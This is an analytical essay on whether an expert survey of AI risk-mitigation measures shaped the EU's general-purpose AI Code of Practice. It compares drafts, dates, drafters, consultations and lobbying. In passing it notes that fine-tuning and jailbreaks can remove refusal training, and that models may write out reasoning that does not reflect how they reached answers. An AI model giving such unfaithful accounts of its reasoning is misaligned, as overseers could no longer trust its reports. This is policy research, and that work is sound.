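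Unlike earlier drafts, the final text also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, and requires providers to take account of how they release the model. Providers therefore have less choice than the list suggests. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights could hardly rely on refusal training alone, because a little fine-tuning can remove it. The same training might be acceptable for a closed model with good filters.

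Later evidence supports the decision not to fix a list. A code that ranked safeguards by the 2024 ratings would have put data curation well below filtering, although curation is one of the few safeguards that still offer some protection after a model is released for download. The evidence is less favourable to the final text's own example of curation, which concerns data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as writing out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Results that O'Brien and colleagues published a month after the final text suggest that curation is better at removing specialised knowledge than at preventing undesirable tendencies.

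Flexibility also has a disadvantage, because a company can choose a weak safeguard and overstate how well it works. Signatories must therefore tell the AI Office which safeguards they use, how these meet the robustness test and where they fall short. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared published practices with the Code's third draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the final text. It also covered DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but listed no framework for them.

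The quality of such comparisons depends on the documents they draw on. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Moonshot's before-and-after scores are more informative. If signatories published similar figures for each safeguard, along with the number of harmless requests it blocks, outsiders could judge whether a company had chosen its safeguards well.

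## What the survey contributed to the Code

There is no publicly known evidence that anyone drafting the Code used the survey, and such evidence would be needed to show that the survey changed it. Most of the measures that the 76 experts recommended appear in the final Code in some form, and Uuk and colleagues wanted their work to inform the EU's guidance. But both could be true even if no drafter had read the paper.

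### No known citation, submission or statement

No citation of the survey in a draft or its explanatory notes has come to light, nor has a submission from its authors or a chair's statement crediting it. These would be the clearest evidence that it contributed to the Code. The chairs described their sources only in general terms. In the first draft, published by the European Commission, they mentioned the public consultation, "the evolving literature on AI Governance", international approaches and older EU codes such as the one on disinformation. In the third draft, they added industry best practice and the experience of providers. The governance literature they mentioned may include the survey, along with hundreds of other papers.

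The Future of Life Institute, Uuk's employer, takes part in formal consultations. Uuk submitted *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) on its behalf, responding to the Commission's proposed rules for evaluating models and penalising providers. No comparable submission on the Code's drafts is publicly known.

The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the survey did not influence the Code. Legal texts rarely cite research, and participants did not always publish what they sent. For example, a group of model providers marked its joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* "confidential", and it is public only because it ended up in the German parliament's lobby register. A summary of the survey could also have reached the chairs privately.

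However, the chairs explained many of their changes, and the known explanations give reasons other than the survey. For incident deadlines and whistleblower protections, they cited participants' comments and the fit with existing EU law, not expert opinion on how effective the measures would be.

### What the dates allow

The experts answered in August 2024, and the chairs began work in October. The paper bears the date of the first draft, 14 November, but the authors did not post it on a public preprint server until December. That limits which drafts it could have informed:

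| Version of the Code | Deadline for feedback on the previous version | Could the survey have informed it? |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | 18 September (public consultation) | Only through someone who knew the unpublished results |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 28 November | Possibly, but the paper was not yet public when feedback closed |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 15 January | Yes, participants could cite it |
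| Final text, 10 July 2025 | 30 March | Yes, participants could cite it |

The paper's effects are unlikely to appear in the second draft. The chairs had three weeks to process the feedback on the first draft, and they wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had therefore concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

The survey's main opportunity to influence the Code came between December and July. If it had much influence in those months, the measures the experts liked best should have become stronger, but only some did. The third draft made the rules on incident deadlines and outside assessment stricter, but whistleblower protection became much weaker and near misses stayed largely outside the reporting rules.

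The survey team could also have shared early results before any draft existed, because the AI Office's consultation allowed each respondent to upload one document. It is unknown whether the team did so.

### People who worked on both

Three of the Code's vice-chairs had some connection with the survey:

- Rishi Bommasani was a co-author. The paper names Bommasani's role in the drafting and declares the study unrelated to it.
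- Markus Anderljung reviewed the paper.
- Marta Ziosi was one of the 76 respondents.

Bommasani was vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright, which did not write the rules on systemic risk. Ziosi worked on risk assessment. Anderljung was in the governance group, whose part of the first draft included outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anderljung's link is the most relevant of the three because these measures are among the survey's highest rated.

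The links show that the results could have reached the drafters before publication, but not that anyone relied on them. Anderljung had also co-written GovAI's 2023 survey, so would already have known that experts favoured outside audits. Ziosi's answers could change an agreement rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

People who later helped write the Code advised on the survey or answered it, so they may also have influenced its results. Some agreement between the survey and the Code would therefore be unsurprising even if the drafters had ignored those results. European AI policy is a small field, and it would be hard to find 76 specialists with no ties to the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs.

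The survey may also have influenced the Code through Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical mitigation. He also led the International AI Safety Report of early 2025, whose remarks on expert opinion are close to the survey's main finding, so he may well have known of the survey before the third draft. But the report's caution about the evidence does not amount to recommending that the ratings be written into law.

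### What the AI Office had already asked

The AI Office's own consultation resembled the survey. Its form listed about 50 practices for managing systemic risk, and respondents said how far they agreed that providers should adopt each one. They could choose from two options for agreeing, only one for disagreeing, a neutral answer, and "I don't know". *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), by the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, reproduces the form with the group's answers.

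About 20 of the survey's 27 measures have a clear counterpart on the form, including risk thresholds, third-party audits, whistleblower protections, safety cases, know-your-customer checks, staged release, bug bounties and near-miss reporting. Safety drills and the pre-registration of large training runs are the clearest exceptions.

The form went online on 30 July 2024, before the experts answered in August, so their ratings cannot have put these measures on the AI Office's agenda. The survey team's list of measures could have, because a version of it existed at the June workshop. Both documents describe unlearning as removing "specific harmful capabilities", but that wording does not show who borrowed from whom, or whether both used an older source.

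The questions also differed, since the AI Office asked what providers should do, while Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would reduce a particular risk. Anyone with relevant expertise could answer the AI Office's consultation, including companies with an obvious interest in the outcome.

The European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), a background paper for the consultation, said the answers would form the basis of the first draft. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024), the AI Office presented initial results at the opening plenary on 30 September, with a fuller publication planned for that autumn. The most detailed public account of those results appears to be from CEPIC (2024), a picture agency association that attended the plenary.

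CEPIC reports that 427 respondents took part. Industry made up 32%, rightsholders 25%, civil society 16% and academia 13%. About 90% supported data governance, and the same share supported designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. Unlearning was also among the top priorities for technical mitigation, but it came last in the expert survey.

The two groups may have had different uses in mind. CEPIC describes the technique as unlearning "problematic data", which for a picture agency could mean photographs that a company had used without permission. The survey's experts were asked about dangerous capabilities. The Code does not include unlearning among its examples of safeguards, which puts it closer to the experts than to the consultation. Of all the matches, this one perhaps most suggests that the survey influenced the Code, but the drafters included specialists who could have doubted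 such an immature technique on their own.

CEPIC lists traceability, a risk-management framework, transparency reports, human oversight and resources for managing risk as the internal governance measures with broad support. Outside audits and whistleblower protections are not on the list, but the Code's first draft contained both, so the drafters evidently did more than copy the most popular answers. Audits may have been popular with everyone except providers, since CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reported that providers disagreed with other participants about them at the plenary.

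### How much weight industry and civil society had

Providers were few but had better access than other participants. CCIA (2024), the technology lobby group, complained that providers made up only 5% of the participants in the drafting, which would be about 50 of the nearly 1,000 people at the first plenary. CCIA argued that this risked contradicting the AI Act, which gives other groups only a supporting role.

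The providers also had a separate workshop with the chairs before the first draft. The European Commission announced that the chairs could base their questions on the providers' consultation answers. The discussion took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets attendees use what they hear without revealing who said it. The other participants would receive only high-level minutes. When the first draft appeared, the Commission said it was based on the consultation and this workshop.

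After that, participants could comment on each draft through a feedback survey. The third draft records 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. These totals do not show whose comments the chairs adopted, but there is some evidence for the providers. In their joint position paper, they thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and acknowledged some clarifications in the second, though they still had many objections. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* later described an "intense lobbying campaign" by large technology companies, which several associations and non-profits had denounced.

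Providers did not get everything they wanted. CCIA objected to third-party audits in October 2024, before the first draft, but the final Code still requires outside evaluation in many cases. Homo Digitalis, a civil society group, strongly advocated in its consultation answers for independent assessors to help decide which risks are unacceptable. The chairs could therefore have learned from the consultation alone that some people wanted outsiders involved.

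So there is at least some documentary evidence that providers' comments changed the text. There is none for the survey.

### Where the ratings and the Code agree

The table compares the survey with the first draft and final text of the Code. "Recommended" means the measure is one of the eight that Uuk and colleagues recommend, and the percentage is its top-ten share.

| Measure | Survey | First draft | Final Code | Fit with the ratings |
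|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Recommended, 64% | Independent expert testing | Required, with two exemptions | Good |
| Incident reports | Recommended, 55% | Serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents, with deadlines | Good, except on near misses |
| Whistleblower protections | Recommended, 54% | Separate measure | Examples of a healthy risk culture | Poor |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | Recommended, 53% | Required | Required | Good, but the Act already required them |
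| Risk-focused governance structures | Recommended, 49% | Separate measure on who owns the risk | Separate commitment | Good |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | Recommended, 45% | Tiers, one of them intolerable without safeguards | Tiers that each company sets | Partial, since no third party sets them |
| Input and output filtering | Recommended, 42% | Not named | Named as an example | Partial |
| Data curation | 33% | Not named | Named as an example | Poor, same status as filtering |
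| Know-your-customer checks | 29% | Not named | Access for vetted users as an example | Poor, same status as filtering |
| Harmlessness training | 17% | Not named | Named as an example | Poor, same status as filtering |
| Unlearning techniques | 9% | Not named | Not named | Good |

All seven recommended measures in the table appear in the final text, and the lowest-rated measure does not. But most of the lower-rated measures appear too, so a measure's inclusion is weak evidence of what the drafters thought of it.

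Comparing the measures' ratings with their status in the Code is a better test of the survey's influence. Among the technical safeguards, higher-rated measures do not have a stronger status. The experts were more than twice as likely to include filtering in their top ten as to include harmlessness training, but under the Code a company may choose either. Drafters who followed the ratings would have had good reason to make filtering compulsory, at least for biological risks.

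Measures for running the company have a stronger status in the Code, and the experts also rated several of them highly. Much of that status comes from the AI Act, because Article 55 had set some of these duties before the survey began. Advanced information security, for example, was not among the eight recommended measures, but it has a whole commitment in the Code because the Act required the drafters to cover it.

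The Act does not explicitly require outside audits, and providers opposed them, so something other than the legal text must have persuaded the drafters to keep the requirement in the Code. The survey could have helped, but so could the many participants who asked for independent assessment.

### A shared stock of ideas

A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the survey and the Code drew on the same documents and company practices. The survey's list grew out of GovAI's earlier one and favoured measures that some companies already used. The Code's chairs named the governance literature and industry best practice among their sources.

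Stelling and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing the third draft's safety measures with documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The drafters could therefore have found precedents for most of the Code in documents companies had already published.

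The comparison by Stelling and colleagues makes a common origin plausible but does not prove it. A relevant passage may commit a company to much less than the Code requires, and the company may not do what its documents say. Companies may also have written some of the documents with the Code in mind, since they had seen a draft by November 2024. Stelling and colleagues looked for precedents and did not try to find out what the chairs had read.

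The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) offers some further support. It lists 831 mitigations extracted from 13 documents, including the 76-expert survey, GovAI's earlier one, the Code's third draft, a British government paper from 2023 and a California bill from 2024. Testing and auditing was the most common of 23 subcategories, with 127 entries. An official looking for ideas in 2024 would have repeatedly come across outside audits without reading the survey.

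MIT's researchers warn that a measure's frequency does not necessarily reflect its importance. The documents also draw on one another, so the 127 entries are far from 127 independent recommendations. Still, the survey's use in the database is confirmed, unlike its use in the Code. The database classifies the survey's measures and the Code's under one scheme, so companies and officials can compare them.

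The survey could have influenced the Code even if both drew on the same sources. A drafter who already favoured audits might have felt more confident after seeing that 64% of the experts put them in their top ten. That reassurance could matter in a dispute with providers, but it would not show in the Code's text. It is a much smaller contribution than supplying the idea, and it is the most anyone can reasonably claim for the survey on the public evidence.

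### How discrimination dropped off the list of required risks

The experts rated every measure against four risks, but the Code's drafters chose a different set and then shortened it:

| Risk | Survey | First draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Rated | Listed | Specified |
| Cyberattacks | Rated as part of disruption to critical sectors | Listed | Specified |
| Harm to democracy | Rated | Listed under persuasion and manipulation | Partly covered by harmful manipulation |
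| Discrimination | Rated | Listed if illegal and large-scale | Not specified |
| Loss of control | Not rated | Listed | Specified |
| Automated AI research | Not rated | Listed | Not specified separately |

The first draft would have required signatories to treat all six listed risks as systemic. They could also consider others, such as major accidents, large-scale surveillance and damage to critical infrastructure. The chairs asked participants which of these to move to the main list.

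Some participants thought the list already had the wrong priorities. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, objected that it favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over proven risks to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face similarly warned that work on the listed categories would leave fewer resources for risks with better evidence.

The drafters moved further in the direction these critics opposed, and by the third draft providers could choose whether to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy, including discrimination. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested that they had never intended this. The final text requires every signatory to assess four specified risks. A provider must also consider whether its model poses others, but it has much more freedom to conclude that discrimination is not a systemic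 risk for its model.

The drafters can reasonably argue that discrimination does not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models also discriminate. The critics can reply that the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and that a biased model does more damage when thousands of products depend on it. The survey could not have settled the matter, because neither argument depends on which safeguards work best.

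The change left part of the survey without an obvious use. Each expert gave 108 ratings, 27 of them on bias and discrimination. These ratings produced some of the survey's more distinctive results, such as advanced access for outside researchers ranking first. The Safety and Security chapter does not require a signatory to act on these results if it decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

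The ratings for democratic processes apply somewhat better to the Code, because its harmful manipulation risk covers some threats to elections. It does not cover others the experts may have had in mind, such as a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date. Of the four risks in the final text, only CBRN closely matches a category the experts rated, and the survey has no ratings for loss of control.
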